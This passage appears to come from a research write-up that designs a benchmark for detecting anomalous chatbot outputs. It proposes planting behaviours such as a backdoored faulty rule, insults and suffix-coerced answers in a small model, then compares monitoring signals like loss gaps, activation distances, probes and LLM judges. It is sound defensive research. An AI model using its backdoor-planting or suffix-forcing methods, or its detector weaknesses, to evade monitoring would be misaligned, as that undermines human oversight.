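A benchmark for chatbots could start with one open model of about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run many times. The benchmark's developers would train the model to show several planted behaviours, using at least as much ordinary chat data as planted examples. They would then repeat the test with activation differences. If an agent can still name the planted subjects, the planting is too obvious.

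*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) points out that many applications have several processes that generate anomalies, and recommends varying how different the anomalies are from each other. Five types would cover most of the cases discussed so far:

| Anomaly | How to create it | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Stray foreign words | Disturb the token probabilities at a few positions | The user asks for words in that language |
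| Threat or insult | Train the model to insult users on a few varied prompts | The user asks for an insult as a line of dialogue |
| Answer from a faulty rule | Train a backdoor that switches the rule | The same answer with a decoy phrase in the prompt |
| Endless repetition | Change the sampling settings until the model loops | The user asks for a repeated phrase |
| Coerced answer | Search for a meaningless suffix that forces a chosen answer | The same answer to a question for which it is correct |

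The decoy phrase should appear in the fine-tuning data as often as the real trigger but have no effect on the answer. This tests whether a detector has found the faulty rule or only a familiar phrase, which the added names in the quirky-model experiments could not show.

A reader suggested the coerced answers in a comment on Jenner and colleagues' post. An optimised suffix could make a model answer "170" to any sum, including one that equals 170, so the text of the answer would be identical in the normal and anomalous cases. When 170 is correct, it is hard to know how much the suffix contributed to the answer, so the test should mainly use sums where 170 is wrong. A text-only judge that sees the prompt would also detect the odd suffix, so normal prompts should sometimes contain random characters.

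Nobody should use the coerced answers to train a probe, choose a layer, write the judge's instructions or decide how to combine detectors, so that those answers can test the detectors on a truly new type of anomaly. The developers could also leave out each of the other four types in turn. Ahmed and Courville recommend repeated tests of this kind because a single choice of held-out classes might favour a method by accident.

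The normal responses should include both ordinary chat and responses about harmless subjects that are missing from the trusted set. The benchmark should report a false-positive rate for each group.

### Running every signal on the same responses

Each detector would receive the same prompts and finished responses:

| Signal | What it needs | What it may learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's loss | The writer's token probabilities | Trusted responses, for the threshold |
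| Loss gap with an earlier checkpoint | One reading by the checkpoint | Trusted responses, for the threshold |
| Loss gap with an unrelated model | One reading by that model | Trusted responses, for the threshold |
| Token-level KL divergence | Full distributions from writer and checkpoint | Trusted responses, for the threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | The writer's activations | Trusted responses |
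| SAE reconstruction error | The writer's activations and an SAE | Trusted responses and general text |
| Probe | The writer's activations | Trusted responses and labelled anomalies |
| Language-model judge | Prompt and response | A written instruction |

An earlier checkpoint saved just before the behaviours are planted would have an unrealistic advantage as a reference, because it lacks the behaviours that the detector should find. The developers should plant some behaviours before saving the checkpoint and others afterwards. The loss gap would probably miss many of the earlier ones, because both models share them. Repeating the test with the unrelated model would show whether a different reference can recover them.

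Small implementation choices could decide the result. The benchmark should summarise each token-level signal by both its mean over the whole response and its highest average over a short window. The SAE should be trained on activations from the altered model, because otherwise a high reconstruction error might only reflect the fine-tuning. The benchmark should report probe results separately for 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, because the ADBench results suggest that the number of labels can matter more than the algorithm.

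The judge should be a different model from any used to label the data. Its prompt should have it assess whether the response is unusual for a normal assistant, without listing the planted behaviours. A score from 1 to 10 would produce too many ties. If 0.5% of normal responses received a 10, no threshold could give a false-positive rate between 0 and 0.5%. The probability the judge assigns to the word "yes" would allow finer thresholds.

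A good benchmark also includes some baselines that need very little compute: response length, the least likely token, PCA error and the quantile rule applied to activations. An elaborate detector that can't beat these isn't worth deploying.

### How many normal responses are enough?

The main result should be recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. AUROC can be a secondary measure, although Ahmed and Courville leave it out because normal cases greatly outnumber anomalies in their tests.

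Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.01% takes a lot of data. If a detector wrongly flags each normal response with probability $p$, the expected number of false alarms in $n$ independent responses is $np$. For small $p$, this number has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. To estimate the rate to within a fraction $h$ of its value with 95% confidence therefore requires about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{h^2\,p}$$

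With $p = 0.0001$ and $h = 0.2$, the answer is 960,000. The table shows how uncertain the estimate would be with fewer responses, if the observed rate was exactly 0.01%:

| Normal responses | False alarms | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.002% to 0.029% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% to 0.018% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.008% to 0.012% |

The test suggested earlier for a limit of 0.01%, which requires 30,000 responses without a false alarm, is harsh. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.005%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. If the test instead used 195,000 responses and allowed up to 12 false alarms, the same detector would pass about 80% of the time, and passing would still give 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

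These calculations assume independent responses. If a million responses came from 10,000 prompts with 100 samples each, one strange prompt could cause many of the false alarms. With a correlation of 0.1 between the alarms for samples from the same prompt, the million responses would be worth only about 92,000 independent ones. It is better to use a different prompt for nearly every response. Where prompts do repeat, a bootstrap should resample whole prompts. (A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result.)

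The thresholds should come from a separate collection of normal responses. If the collection has 200,000 responses, a threshold at the 20th-highest score gives a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, with a relative standard deviation of 22%.

At this scale, some of the "normal" responses will be anomalous. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic, a million responses would include over 3,000 with fabricated facts. A detector that correctly flagged a few of them could appear to exceed its allowance of 100 false alarms. People should read every supposedly normal response that a detector flags at the strictest threshold, without knowing which detector flagged it. With eight detectors, they would read at most about 800 responses.

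### Comparing detectors, their costs and their combinations

Far fewer anomalies are needed. With 400 of each type, a recall of 50% has a 95% interval of about 45% to 55%. Comparisons between detectors are more precise than this because every detector is tested on the same anomalies. Suppose one detector catches 200 of the 400 and another catches 220, with 20 anomalies caught only by the first and 40 only by the second. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. If the detectors had been tested on separate sets of 400, the interval would be about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero, so the test wouldn't show which was better. Röchner and colleagues also recommend running detectors that involve randomness several times, from different starting points.

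The benchmark should report the extra computing time for each response alongside recall. The writer's loss adds almost no time, a loss gap requires another model to read the response once, and a judge may need time to write out its reasoning before answering. *BELLS-O* (2026) focuses on these operational trade-offs. The correlation of losses is too slow for the full test, but one H100 could score all the anomalies, their controls and 30,000 normal responses with it in about ten days, enough for a result at 0.1%.

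Combining signals can also increase false alarms. If eight detectors each have a false-positive rate of 0.01%, flagging a response whenever any of them flags it could give a combined rate of up to 0.08%. A fair test keeps the combined rate at 0.01% and compares the combination with the best single detector at that rate.

The gain from combining detectors depends on whether they miss the same anomalies. If two detectors each catch 40% of anomalies at a rate of 0.005%, together they catch 64% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they catch the same ones. Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error use the same activations, so adding a loss gap or a judge to either seems more promising than combining the two. A weighted combination needs labelled anomalies to set the weights, and its recall on the coerced answers would show whether those weights also work for a new kind of anomaly.

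The same method can measure how much a component contributes to a detector. Jenner and colleagues suggest testing a sparse autoencoder by how much simple detectors improve when they use its features. This would mean running Mahalanobis distance on the same responses with and without the autoencoder's features, then comparing recall at the same false-positive rate.
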